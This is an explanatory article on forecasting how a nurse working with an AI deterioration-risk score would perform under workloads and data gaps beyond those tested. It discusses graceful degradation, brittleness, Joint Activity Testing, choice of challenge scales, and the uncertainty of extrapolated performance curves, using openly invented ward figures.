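# Predicting how human-AI systems degrade under challenges beyond the tested range

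## What is being predicted, and why separate tests of people and AI do not settle it

A joint human-AI system consists of people and an AI working on the same task, and it is judged by their combined result. Predicting how such a system degrades means estimating how well it will perform in conditions harder than any in which it has been observed. Organisations face this problem when they try out an AI tool on normal days and then have to rely on it on bad ones.

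Take a nurse on a hospital ward who watches several patients with the help of an AI risk score, a number that estimates how likely each patient is to deteriorate over the next few hours. Before adopting the score, the hospital tries it out on ordinary shifts. Each nurse has between four and eight patients, laboratory results arrive on time, and nurse and score together catch nine out of ten patients who are getting worse. Then a bad flu week fills the ward and the same nurse has fourteen. Nobody has measured what happens at fourteen. (These numbers are invented, though researchers have run experiments with nurses on much the same task.)

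The nurse and the score form the joint system, and its performance is the share of deteriorating patients they catch. A *challenge* is anything that makes the task harder for the joint system, such as more patients, missing data or misleading AI advice. *Intensity* is how much of a given challenge is present, measured on a stated scale, here patients per nurse. The *tested range* is the span of intensities at which someone observed the joint system, here four to eight. Any figure for fourteen is an *extrapolation*, an estimate of performance at an intensity outside that range. The hospital observed the joint system catching nine out of ten, but even a carefully computed figure for fourteen is a prediction that needs its own support.

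The nurse also matters most on bad days. Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can increase the problems with its human operator, who is usually left responsible for abnormal conditions. If the hospital keeps a nurse in charge because the score might fail in a crisis, a trial on ordinary shifts gives little evidence about the job the hospital most needs her to do.

### Degrading, breaking and stretching

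*Graceful degradation* is a gradual loss of performance as challenge rises, without sudden collapse. In research on minds and machines, the idea goes back to the mid-1970s. One of its sources is David Marr, who built computational models of human vision at MIT. His *Early Processing of Visual Information* (1975) set out four principles for designing complex information-processing systems, including graceful degradation. In his later wording, this principle requires that worse input should still yield part of the answer wherever possible. For example, a program that gets only a rough two-dimensional description of a drawing should still work out a rough three-dimensional one. Marr wanted processing to be continuous, so that slightly worse input to one stage would make the next stage's output only slightly worse.

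The other source is a 1975 paper by Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow on what happens when mental processes compete for limited resources such as effort and memory. A process is *resource-limited* if more effort would improve it, and *data-limited* if the quality of the incoming information limits it, so that more effort would not help. For example, a second nurse helps when the first has too much to attend to, but not when both are waiting for a blood result from the laboratory.

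*Course Handout* (Smith, 2003) reproduces Norman and Bobrow's idealised curve of performance against resources, which is more jagged than the word "graceful" suggests. Performance stays at zero until resources reach a minimum, then jumps to a base level. From there it climbs, may level off and climb again, and finally goes flat where data become the limit. A nurse whose time per patient keeps shrinking would move backwards along this curve. Her performance would hold steady at first, then decline, then drop to zero once her time fell below the minimum. A trial confined to the flat stretch at the top of the curve would find no loss and no sign of the decline or the drop.

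That drop is *brittleness*, a sudden, large loss of performance after a small increase in challenge. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, has written about it since 1987. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) places the collapse at a system's boundary, the zone where the system shifts from one regime of performance to another. The boundary moves as conditions change, and the people who run a system easily misjudge where it is and become overconfident.

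A more robust system absorbs a wider range of disruptions, so its boundary lies further out. For example, a ward staffed for ten patients per nurse is more robust than one staffed for eight, but it may collapse just as abruptly at eleven.

Woods's own term, *graceful extensibility*, means a system's ability to stretch its capacity when surprise pushes it to its limits. His standard example is an emergency room that brings in new resources and changes roles and priorities as patient loads change, in the extreme case after a mass casualty event. On the flu ward, the charge nurse might borrow staff from surgery, suspend routine paperwork and have everyone see the sickest patients first. Graceful degradation, by contrast, means only that performance falls gradually as challenges grow. A ward that misses two more deteriorating patients in every hundred for each extra patient per nurse is degrading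 gracefully, even if nobody on it adapts.

The theory behind the term assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. Its central concept is *saturation*, the point at which present demands have used up a system's capacity to respond to the next one. Woods wants managers to watch the risk of saturation by comparing the remaining capacity with what current and coming demands will take. He lists three ways systems fail at this. In decompensation, troubles cascade faster than people can respond, as when a ward calls for help only once it is swamped. Units can also work at cross-purposes, as when borrowing staff from surgery leaves surgery short. Finally, people can get stuck in outdated approaches, such as trusting a score after the mix of patients has changed.

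People hide a system's brittleness, which makes its performance harder to predict. In his lecture abstract *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods calls it an empirical finding that systems as designed are more brittle than their stakeholders realise, and that they fail less often than they might because people fill the gaps. If so, a level performance curve between four and eight patients is equally consistent with a ward that has plenty in reserve and one whose nurses are skipping breaks and have almost nothing left.

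Support for the theory comes mostly from case studies. Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues (2021), in *Graceful extensibility in asset management*, compared its ten propositions with the history of the Fyra V250, a high-speed train for the Netherlands and Belgium that left service in January 2013, weeks after its first commercial run. Most of the patterns matched. But the researchers picked the case because it was a known failure, and they knew the outcome when they coded the documents. The match is evidence that the theory describes how organisations fail, but not that anyone could use it to predict the number of patients at which a hospital ward will fail.

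Calling a whole system graceful or brittle is also misleading, because the answer depends on the challenge. Adding patients takes minutes from the time the nurse gives each one, and the loss may build up slowly. Suppose instead that she keeps six patients, but the laboratory falls behind and the software fills each missing result with a normal value. With one result missing, the scores hardly change. With two missing, the scores of several patients with serious infections fall below the alert threshold together, and the nurse, who has learned that no alert means no problem, does not check on them. The ward therefore degrades gracefully as patients are added but is brittle when data are missing. The missing-data failure is plausible, since the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that neural-network algorithms can perform poorly on data presented even slightly differently from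 their training data.

### Why two separate accuracies leave the joint accuracy open

Testing the nurse alone at fourteen patients, testing the score alone on data from a past surge, and combining the results does not establish how the two will perform together. Marr warned neurophysiologists against a similar shortcut in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), writing that complex systems are not "a simple extrapolation of the properties of their elementary components". He was writing about neurons, but some arithmetic is enough to show the same for a nurse and a score.

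Suppose the nurse alone is right about whether a patient is getting worse for 80 of 100 patients, and the score alone is right for 70. When the two agree, the nurse keeps the shared answer, and when they disagree, she picks one of the two.

- If the two never make a mistake on the same patient, both are right about 50 patients and exactly one is right about the other 50. A nurse who always sides with the right answer gets all 100 correct. One who always sides with the wrong answer gets 50.
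- If the score is right only about patients whom the nurse also judges correctly, both are wrong about 20 patients, and the joint result must fall between 70 and 80.

Separate accuracies of 80 and 70 per cent are compatible with a joint accuracy anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent. Joint accuracy depends on how much the person's and the AI's mistakes overlap and on *reliance*, the degree to which the person's decision follows the AI's advice. The important thing about reliance is whether the person follows good advice more readily than bad.

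Even this arithmetic overstates what separate tests can show, because it assumes that advice doesn't change the nurse's own judgment. If she sees a low score from the AI first, she may skip the bedside check that would have given her the right answer, and a high score may send her back to a chart she had already closed. The 80 per cent she achieved alone then no longer describes her judgment when she works with the AI.

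Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (by 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (by 0.23). The AI in those experiments is now old, and they did not sort the results by how hard the working conditions were.

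One set of results they discuss is more useful here than the averages. The experimenters used the same design, interface and pool of participants for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Averaging the separate accuracies would give 64 and 77 per cent, and taking the better of the two would give 73 and 81. Neither rule predicts either result correctly. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at telling when to trust it, but two tasks are too few to test this hypothesis. A review by Tong (2026), *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, still describes people with AI as tending to do worse on decisions than the AI alone, though it synthesises earlier work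 and reports no new experiment.

Harder conditions make the problem worse. A surge can lower both the nurse's accuracy and the score's, and it can also change which mistakes they share and how often she goes along with the score because she has no time to check it. Testing the nurse and the score separately would show the drops in accuracy but miss the other two changes. This is a reason to test people and AI together while raising the challenge, as Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* proposes.

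### Three kinds of step outside the tested range

Testing people and AI together shows how they perform under the tested conditions. How much the results help predict performance under other conditions depends on how those conditions differ from the tested ones.

The simplest departure from the tested range is a larger amount of a challenge that was already tested, such as fourteen patients per nurse instead of eight, with everything else as it was in the trial. In this case, an analyst can plot joint performance against patients per nurse and extend the curve. This assumes that whatever caused the losses between four and eight patients will keep causing them in the same way up to fourteen. If nurses reach their minimum time per patient at eleven, the assumption fails, and the data from four to eight patients may show no sign of it.

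A new combination of tested challenges is easier to overlook. Suppose the trial included shifts with eight patients and prompt laboratory results, and shifts with four patients and late results, but none with eight patients and late results. Each challenge is within its tested range, but the combination is untested. Two challenges with five levels each have 25 combinations, and raising one challenge at a time from the easiest setting covers only nine of them.

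Adding the losses from two separate curves predicts the combined loss only if the challenges do not interact, and on a ward they probably do. Nurses compensate for late results by checking patients more often at the bedside, and extra patients leave them less time to do so. Losses of five and six percentage points measured separately could easily become thirty when both challenges occur together. Testers therefore have to test the challenges in combination, which multiplies the number of trials, or justify a model of how they interact.

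Engineers treat combinations of failures as a distinct problem. *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation* proposes measuring how gracefully a computer system degrades under multiple combinations of component failures. Systems that include people have more possible causes of degradation. *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems*, a NASA study of air traffic control, notes that most research on graceful degradation had looked mainly at technological causes. It considers technology, the environment, the human operator and possible interactions among them.

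A new kind of challenge is the hardest case because none of the trial's scales covers it. In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, Woods gives early COVID-19 care as an example. Existing guidelines suggested responding aggressively to low blood oxygen, and clinicians facing an unfamiliar disease did not know whether to put patients on ventilators quickly or to hold off. Even an accurate curve of performance against patients per nurse would not have helped them decide.

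Changes less dramatic than a pandemic can also take a system beyond its tested range. The National Academies describe an AI for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The problems came from the clinics' surroundings and working conditions, and researchers found them only by visiting. In the same report, the Academies write that researchers still had to develop methods for testing human-AI teams at or beyond the limits of the AI's competence.

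The flu week on the ward could involve all three departures at once: more patients, a laboratory running late because every ward is sending it samples, and perhaps a strain that makes people deteriorate in a pattern new to the score. A curve from the trial covers the increase in patients, and crossed tests could cover the laboratory delay. For the new strain, the hospital can at least find out beforehand how many extra staff it could call in and how quickly they would arrive, though this doesn't show how many deteriorating patients they would catch.

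## Choosing a scale for challenge and a measure of joint performance

To extend the ward's performance curve to fourteen patients per nurse, we need a scale of challenge for the horizontal axis and a measure of how well the nurse and the score do together for the vertical axis. Different choices of scale and measure can lead to very different predictions from the same trial.

### The steps of Joint Activity Testing

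Dane Morey and Michael Rayo, of Ohio State University's Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory (CSEL), built *Joint Activity Testing* around a graph of this kind. Morey and Rayo designed it to help testers anticipate how people and machines will respond to scenarios that nobody tested. A study they published in June 2025 makes a good worked example. More than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses took part, according to Ohio State's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025), and the method's developers describe the design in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). A test goes roughly like this:

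1. Testers pick a joint task whose result they can judge. In the nursing study, the task was to review an intensive-care patient's data and decide how worried to be.
2. They list what makes the task harder. To learn which situations can arise and how complex they get, the National Academies recommend watching the work in the field and interviewing the people who do it.
3. They build cases that run from mild to severe on each challenge. The nursing study used ten historical cases, with AI predictions that ranged from very accurate to badly misleading.
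4. People work on the cases with and without the AI. The nursing study had four conditions: no AI, an AI estimate of the chance of an emergency, AI annotations on the patient's vital signs, and both together. Without the first condition, nobody could tell a hard case from a case that bad advice had made hard.
5. Testers score the joint result. Nurses rated their concern from 1 to 10, and they did well if they gave high ratings to patients who became emergencies and low ratings to the rest.
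6. Testers plot the scores against the intensity of the challenge. Extending the curves past the tested range turns the graph into an *extensibility plot*.

The third step is easy to get wrong. *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a competition in which AI agents had to reach a reward in a simulated arena. Most rewards lay at distances between 20 and 35, and none lay between 5 and 10 or between 45 and 50. Distance was also strongly correlated (0.66) with whether the reward lay in front of the agent or behind it, so it is hard to tell which of the two caused a failure. A hospital would have the same problem if all its eight-patient shifts were night shifts.

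Recruiting more people makes the average for each case more precise but does not fill the gaps between the levels of challenge tested. A study with ten cases can measure performance at ten levels at most, even if hundreds of nurses take part.

The 2020 version of the method tracked performance along one dimension of challenge. CSEL's October 2021 poster, *Joint Activity Testing*, described a move towards several dimensions and summarised the method's use in four domains. Morey and Rayo report that the laboratory has used it in healthcare and intelligence analysis, among other areas. In a later description, they combine the measures of performance and challenge in "Joint Performance Graphs", which show how a system trades efficiency against accuracy as the task gets harder. They list prediction beyond the test conditions among the method's advantages. They designed the method to make such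 predictions, but confirming that it can would take a second test at the predicted intensity.

The method is also slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm, and it takes considerable planning and expertise, according to AI Frontiers. Its developers are writing software that speeds up building test cases, and a guide to simpler analyses.

### What a scale of challenge needs

Testers must be able to place a case on the scale without knowing how people did on it, so they can't call a case hard because people failed it.

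Suppose twenty nurses each review ten cases, and the testers rank the cases by how many nurses got them wrong. Performance will fall steadily along this ranking because the ranking is based on the same results. It would fall even if the ten cases were equally hard. If every nurse had an 80 per cent chance of being right on every case, luck alone would typically put the score on the best-answered case near 95 per cent and the worst-answered near 65. The graph would appear to show performance declining as cases get harder, but it couldn't be used to predict performance on a new case, which has no rank until nurses have tried it.

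Testers could take the ranking from a separate group of nurses who work without the AI. This removes the circularity, but an untried case still has no rank, and the ranks depend on who was in the group. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, criticize a similar dependence in item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of test questions from the answers. Its estimates depend strongly on which systems took the test.

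Zhou and colleagues wrote rubrics instead. They defined 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, and described levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three example questions for each level. A language model then applied the rubrics to 16,108 test questions. Anyone can rate a question this way before any system has answered it. The ratings predicted whether each of 15 language models would get a particular question right, and on new tasks and benchmarks they outperformed the alternatives the researchers tried. This is good evidence that independent scales help with prediction, but the study tested AI systems working alone, and the new benchmarks were not necessarily harder than the old ones.

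A scale should also be ordered so that performance falls as the challenge increases. Burnell and colleagues checked this with a rank correlation, which equals 1 when success falls at every step. Across all the agents in the competition, the correlation was 1.00 for moving the reward from front to back, 0.80 for shrinking it and 0.60 for moving it further away. It was −0.50 for moving the reward from left to right, which should make no difference. They recommend testing such supposedly irrelevant features too, and found that one agent coped with rewards on its left but not on its right.

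It is harder to make the steps on the scale equal. If going from four patients to five adds much less work than going from seven to eight, "two percentage points lost per extra patient" is an average over steps that add different amounts of work, and there is little reason to expect it to hold at fourteen patients.

Finally, testers must be able to work out the intensity of situations that have not happened yet. They can easily do this with patients per nurse, but not with a nurse's own sense of her workload. Segall, Joines and Baldwin (2022) simulated abnormal heart rhythms in working hospital units and found that nurses responded more slowly as their perceived workload rose, but testers cannot ask a nurse how busy she felt on a future shift. She may also feel overloaded because she has already fallen behind, in which case the scale again depends partly on the performance it is meant to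 predict.

### Four candidate scales for patient monitoring

| Scale | Equal steps? | Computable for an untested case? | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients per nurse | Only if patients are alike | Yes | None |
| Share of readings missing | No, some readings matter more | Yes | All of them |
| Subtlety of the signs | Depends on the rule used | Only with a written rule | No sign at all |
| Misleadingness of the AI's score | Probably not | Yes, if the testers set the score and the outcome | A completely wrong score |

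Patients differ so much that adding one per nurse can increase the challenge slightly or enormously, even though patients per nurse looks like the cleanest of these scales. *Alarms Research*, from AAMI, a US association for medical instrumentation, gives hospital data in which monitors produced an average of 95.6 alarms per patient per day, with a median of 34.2 and a standard deviation of 124.2. Half the patients set off about 34 alarms a day or fewer, while a patient one standard deviation above the average sets off about 220.

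Counting alarms instead of patients would fix this, but the count would depend on the alarm settings. The same data suggested that raising the upper heart-rate limit from 120 to 130 beats per minute would cut heart-rate alarms by more than half. Two wards with identical patients could therefore score very differently on an alarm scale because of one setting.

Minutes of work may be a better scale for challenge. *Implantable cardiac monitors* calculates the daily work of checking heart recordings that implanted devices send to a clinic. A hundred patients each produce 0.40 recordings a day, and staff review 105 recordings an hour, so the work takes 23 minutes a day. An AI filter reduces this to 13.1 minutes. The same calculation for a hypothetical clinic with 3,000 patients gives more than eleven hours of work a day without the filter.

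However, 105 an hour is an average over five sites, whose rates ranged from 27 to 150. A hundred patients would take about 90 minutes a day at the slowest site and about 16 at the fastest. Staff may also speed up when busy, and speed is part of the performance the scale is supposed to predict. Testers should therefore measure the review rate at an ordinary load and keep it fixed when they calculate the challenge.

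Missing readings are easy to count, but it is hard to judge how much each one matters. If a patient's oxygen level is falling, a late temperature reading may matter little, while a missing oxygen reading may hide the whole problem. Testers could weight each reading by how much the AI's score changes without it, but this would not account for how useful the reading is to the nurse.

A scale for subtlety needs the most work. AI Frontiers gives the imaginary example of an AI that misses a slow, steady rise in a patient's heart rate over several hours. Subtlety could be measured by how fast the signs change, so that a rise of thirty beats per minute counts as subtler over ten hours than over one. Where no single number is adequate, clinicians could rate cases with a rubric like those of Zhou and colleagues. They should rate them without seeing the trial's results, and preferably without knowing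 what happened to the patient, since knowing the outcome makes the signs look obvious.

We can define how misleading a score is as its distance from what happened. If a patient became an emergency, a score of 90 per cent was off by 10 points and a score of 5 per cent was off by 95. Equal steps on this scale probably don't have equal effects, because a nurse may treat 5 and 15 per cent alike but react quite differently to 45 and 55.

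The last column of the table matters most for extrapolation. On this definition, no score can be off by more than 100 points. A test that includes a score of 0 per cent for a patient who then collapses has reached the end of the scale, leaving nothing beyond it to predict. A workload test can never reach the end of its scale, because a ward can always admit another patient. Zhou and colleagues likewise combine 18 open-ended demand scales with a separate scale, ending at 100, for how hard it is to guess the answer.

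Testing up to the end of the scale does not cover every condition that could affect joint performance. A wrong score could mislead a nurse more when it comes with persuasive annotations, and it could do more harm when she has fourteen patients. The hospital also can't know during a shift which scores are wrong. To predict performance over a whole shift, it needs both the curve of performance against error and an estimate of how often each degree of error will occur.

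### How the scale shapes the extrapolation

Suppose the ward's trial found that nurse and score together caught 96 per cent of deteriorating patients when each nurse had four patients, and 90 per cent when each had eight. If an analyst extends a straight line through these two points, the result depends on what the horizontal axis measures.

Performance drops by 1.5 percentage points for each extra patient when patients per nurse is plotted on a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance, it drops by 6 points per doubling. The analyst could also use the minutes per hour that the nurse has for each patient, which fall from 15 to 7.5 as the load goes from four patients to eight. On this scale, performance drops by 0.8 points for each minute lost.

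| Patients per nurse | Straight line in patients | Straight line in doublings | Straight line in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (tested) | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 6 | 93% | 92.5% | 92% |
| 8 (tested) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 14 | 81% | 85% | 87% |
| 28 | 60% | 79% | 86% |

Each of these lines is straight on its own scale and curved on the other two. At 14 patients, one line gives 19 per cent as the share of deteriorating patients the ward misses, and another gives 13 per cent. The gap between these two lines is very large at 28 patients.

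More data from inside the tested range would be of limited help. At six patients per nurse, the first two lines differ by half a percentage point, and the hospital would have to observe about 10,000 deteriorating patients to measure performance with a margin of error that small.

The scale in minutes also gives the absurd prediction that the nurse and the score would still catch 84 per cent if the nurse had no time for any patient. Checking what a line implies at the extremes is easy, and it can rule out a scale that fits the trial perfectly. The check also counts against the linear scale, on which performance falls to zero at 68 patients and then becomes negative. Choosing among lines that pass such checks requires knowledge of the work. If the nurse's performance falls because time runs out, minutes are the natural unit, but a straight line is the wrong shape, since the first minute with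 a patient is surely worth more than the fifteenth.

### Why an average hides the pattern

The most common mistake with the vertical axis is to average performance over all the cases. Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that completes 62.5 per cent of its journeys safely, on roads that vary in straightness and visibility. The average doesn't describe how the car performs now or predict how it will perform on a new journey. The breakdown below uses invented figures to show two cars with this same average.

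| | Clear, straight | Clear, winding | Foggy, straight | Foggy, winding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Car B | 65% | 60% | 65% | 60% | 62.5% |

Car A is safe to use in clear weather, and its owner knows when to leave it in the garage, whereas car B is never safe. In a month of constant fog, with journeys split evenly between straight and winding roads, car A's average would drop to 25 per cent and car B's would stay the same, without any change to either car.

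An average depends on the mix of cases as much as on the system. In another of their examples, an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 navigation trials, and the testers then add 1,000 trials with the reward straight ahead. If the agent passes all of these, its success rate rises to 95 per cent, though it navigates no better. A hospital that tests its AI score mostly on quiet shifts inflates its results in the same way.

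Burnell and colleagues also measured how much the breakdown improves prediction. They held back a quarter of the results from 68 agents on 99 simple tasks. Predicting success or failure from each agent's average was wrong 33.6 per cent of the time. Adding the size, distance and position of the reward reduced the error to 20.6 per cent. The held-back results came from the same set of tasks, so the improvement was measured only inside the tested range.

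The danger of relying on an average is greater for joint systems, because good advice improves people's performance and bad advice worsens it. AI Frontiers notes that frequent small benefits can hide rare but catastrophic failures. If an AI slightly improves nurses' judgment in nineteen cases and ruins it in the twentieth, the average may still go up.

The rule for counting a success can also make performance appear to decline when it hasn't. Zhou and colleagues note that ten simple additions become a hard test if every answer has to be right, though no single addition is any harder. Suppose the joint judgement of the nurse and the score has a 95 per cent chance of being correct for each patient, whatever the load. If a shift counts as a success only when every judgement is correct, and errors are independent, the success rate is 81 per cent with four patients, 66 per cent with eight and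 49 per cent with fourteen. The share of patients judged correctly would show no decline.

### Separate curves for speed and accuracy

People under pressure can often protect accuracy by taking longer. Suppose nurses on the ward judge 95 per cent of alerts correctly at every load in the trial, but their average delay before responding grows from two minutes with four patients to four minutes with six and nine minutes with eight. Accuracy alone would suggest that the ward has plenty of spare capacity, and the increasingly steep rise in delay is the only sign in the data that it may not.

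Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) list decision quality and timeliness as separate measures in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, their guidance for US Department of Defense testers. They also want measures of the team itself that are quantitative, relevant to the mission and, if possible, objective. They warn that outcomes alone can miss vulnerabilities, since a person or a machine may perform poorly without harming the team's result. On the ward, a passing colleague may catch the nurse's mistake, and the trial would record a success.

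*A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) simulates a ground vehicle crossing a network of roads that may contain mines. A drone scans the road ahead, and a human or an AI judges whether it is clear. The AI is faster, but its accuracy varies more with the terrain. The study compares several ways of dividing the work, measuring travel time and mines hit separately for each. On a larger map with the same density of mines and the same human and AI confidence, the relative performance of some arrangements changed a great deal. This is a reason to include the size of the job among the challenges, but it is weak evidence about how real operators would behave, because the simulated humans followed programmed rules. In one arrangement, for instance, the simulated person became more willing to accept the AI's judgment after each correct call and warier after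 hitting a mine.

Testers sometimes combine speed and accuracy by setting a deadline, such as counting a patient as caught only if the nurse responds within fifteen minutes. The deadline may be medically sensible, but it can make a gradual decline look like brittleness. If nearly every response takes about fourteen minutes at ten patients per nurse and about sixteen at eleven, the success rate falls from almost 100 per cent to almost zero, though the nurses have slowed by only two minutes.

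## Extending a performance curve past the tested range

A trial that measures joint performance at several levels of challenge gives a few points on a graph. To predict performance under harder challenges than those tested, an analyst has to choose a curve, and there is no data on those challenges to check the choice.

### From stretched metal to extensibility plots

These graphs are modeled on those used in materials testing. An engineer clamps a metal bar in a machine that pulls on it. *Stress* is the force on the bar divided by its cross-sectional area, and *strain* is the amount the bar stretches divided by its original length. Under light loads, the bar stretches in proportion to the stress and springs back afterwards. Past its yield point, it stretches much further for each increase in stress and stays stretched, and eventually it snaps.

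David Woods and John Wreathall applied the idea to organisations in *Stress-Strain Plots as a Basis for Assessing System Resilience*, a book chapter reissued in 2016. They proposed plotting how a group of people and machines working together stretches as demands change. *Fundamental*, a post on web engineering, applies the analogy to websites under heavy traffic and then to the teams that run them. The question in both cases is whether anyone would notice that the system was close to failure. Woods also compares a system's collapse at its boundary to the brittle failure of materials under stress.

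Metals also show why extrapolation is risky. Ordinary structural steel and high-strength steel are almost equally stiff, so their stress-strain curves nearly coincide under light loads, but the stronger steel can take several times the stress before it yields. Engineers can't work out the yield point from the slope of the early part of the curve, so they pull sample bars until they break. A hospital can't test a ward of real patients to failure, but it can overload a simulated ward.

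Morey, Rayo, Marquisee, Gifford and Fitzgerald presented a way of analysing extensibility plots in *Predicting Graceful Extensibility of Human-Machine Systems* (2020). Each case in a trial supplies one point on the plot, and the analyst fits a curve to the points and extends it past the tested range. Plotting a separate curve for each design of the system can also help a buyer choose between designs.

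Suppose a hospital tests two displays for its AI risk score. One shows only the score, and the other also annotates the patient's vital signs. The table gives the share of deteriorating patients that the nurse and AI catch together, with a straight-line extrapolation to 14 patients per nurse. All the ward figures in this section are invented.

| Patients per nurse | Number only | Number and annotations |
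|---|---|---|
| 4 (tested) | 95% | 92% |
| 6 (tested) | 92% | 91% |
| 8 (tested) | 89% | 90% |
| 14 (extrapolated) | 80% | 87% |

The plain number does better on *level*, averaging 92 per cent over the tested loads against 91 for the annotated display. But its *slope* is worse, because it loses one and a half percentage points per extra patient while the annotated display loses half a point. The lines cross at seven patients, so a hospital that expects surges might prefer the annotated display despite its lower average.

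The slopes are less certain than the levels. If the hospital observed 400 deteriorating patients at each load for each display, the difference of 1.0 point per patient between the two slopes would have a margin of error of about 1.4, so the annotated display's slope might not be flatter at all. The predicted lead of seven points at fourteen patients has a margin of about eleven, even if both lines stay straight.

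The designs can also differ in the load at which they are predicted to collapse, but a straight line can't show this because it falls at a constant rate. It can only show where performance drops below a minimum set by the hospital. With a minimum of 75 per cent, the plain number would fail at about 17 patients and the annotated display at 38, a load at which no nurse could look at everyone. To predict a collapse, the analyst needs a curve that can bend and a reason to expect the bend at a particular load.

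### Three curves through the same points

Taken alone, the detection rates are 95, 92 and 89 per cent for four, six and eight patients per nurse. Three common kinds of curve fit these rates closely. In the formulas, P is the percentage of deteriorating patients caught and x is the number of patients per nurse.

- Straight line: P = a − bx
- Logistic curve: P = 100 / (1 + exp(k(x − m)))
- Line with a breakpoint: P = a − bx up to x = c, and P = a − bc − d(x − c) after that

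For the straight line, a is 101 and b is 1.5, so each extra patient lowers performance by 1.5 points, whether it is the fifth or the fourteenth. In the simplest case where this would hold, the nurse never runs out of ways to cope, never finds new ones, and follows the score equally closely however busy she is. The line can only be an approximation, because it gives 101 per cent for a nurse with no patients.

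The logistic curve stays between 0 and 100 per cent. It falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the bottom. In the formula, exp(z) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power z, m is the load at which the nurse and score catch half the patients, and k sets the steepness. In the best fit, m is about 17.9 and k is about 0.209.

Such a curve can arise if each deteriorating patient has a load above which the nurse and the score would both miss them. The nurse notices a patient with obvious signs even on a very busy shift, but may miss one with faint signs on a quiet shift. If these limits form a rough bell curve around 18 patients per nurse, the share of patients still caught follows a logistic curve. This assumes that a busier ward pushes more patients past their limits without changing how the nurse works or which errors the score makes.

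The line with a breakpoint applies when the work does change, usually because of overload. Up to the breakpoint c, the nurse might absorb extra patients by hurrying and skipping breaks. Beyond it, she can't hurry more or skip more breaks, and each extra patient lowers performance by d points instead of b. Suppose the breakpoint comes at nine patients, and each patient after that lowers performance by eight points.

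| Patients per nurse | Straight line | Logistic curve | Line with a breakpoint at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (tested) | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| 10 | 86% | 84% | 79.5% |
| 11 | 84.5% | 81% | 71.5% |
| 14 | 80% | 69% | 47.5% |

At fourteen patients, the ward misses 20 of every 100 deteriorating patients on the first curve, about 31 on the second and more than 50 on the third.

We can't tell from the fit to the trial which is right. The straight line goes through all three tested points exactly, and the logistic curve is never more than about 0.3 points away. The line with a breakpoint is identical to the straight line up to nine patients, so however many deteriorating patients the hospital observed at loads of up to eight, their detection rates would give it no reason to prefer one of these two lines to the other. The values of nine and eight for c and d have to come from outside the trial, perhaps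 from measurements of how long each task takes or from a simulated surge.

Small changes to a curve can also change its predictions. The plain logistic curve eventually falls to zero, but a ward might have a safety net, such as a rule that any very high score summons an emergency team without the nurse having to act. If it guarantees 60 per cent detection, a logistic curve that levels off at 60 fits the trial about as well and predicts 75 per cent at fourteen patients instead of 69. The trial's three points are all near the top of the curve, so the analyst can learn almost nothing from them about where the bottom is.

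### What an interval leaves out

After choosing a curve, an analyst can calculate how far chance might have shifted the prediction. Suppose again that the trial included 400 deteriorating patients at each load. If the hospital repeated the trial, the three percentages would differ slightly, and so would the line through them. A 95 per cent *confidence interval* is a range of detection rates that allows for this variation. Over many repeated trials, 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true detection rate, provided the curve has the right shape.

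For the straight line, the interval extends about 1.5 points either side of the estimate at six patients, 2.7 at eight and 8 at fourteen. It widens because a small error in the slope has a larger effect farther from the data. The prediction for fourteen patients is 80 per cent, with an interval from 72 to 88.

That interval is for the long-run rate. A hospital preparing for one flu week needs a *prediction interval*, which covers what might happen on a single occasion. Suppose 20 patients deteriorate that week. Even if the long-run rate at fourteen patients per nurse is exactly 80 per cent, the nurse and the score could catch as few as 12 or as many as 19. Adding the uncertainty about the rate itself gives an interval from about 60 per cent of the patients to nearly all of them.

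Both calculations treat every patient as an independent observation. But a nurse's skill and tiredness affect all of her patients, so 400 patients under ten nurses provide less information than 400 patients under 400 nurses, and the correct intervals are wider than the calculated ones.

The more serious omission is the uncertainty about which curve is right. The next table gives the 95 per cent confidence interval at a load of fourteen patients under each curve, first with 400 deteriorating patients at each tested load and then with 4,000.

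| Curve | Prediction | Interval with 400 per load | Interval with 4,000 per load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 80% | 72–88% | 77–83% |
| Logistic curve | 69% | 45–86% | 62–76% |
| Line with a breakpoint | 47.5% | 44–51% | 46–49% |

The line with a breakpoint has the narrowest interval, though it involves the most guesswork. The analyst set the breakpoint and the second slope by hand, and the calculation treats both as known, so the interval reflects only the uncertainty in the first part of the line, up to nine patients.

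More data makes the problem easier to see but doesn't solve it. With 4,000 patients per load, the three intervals no longer overlap, so at least two of them must miss the true rate, even though the analyst calculated each one correctly for its own curve. Hospital staff who saw only the first row would be nearly certain that the true rate was between 77 and 83 per cent.

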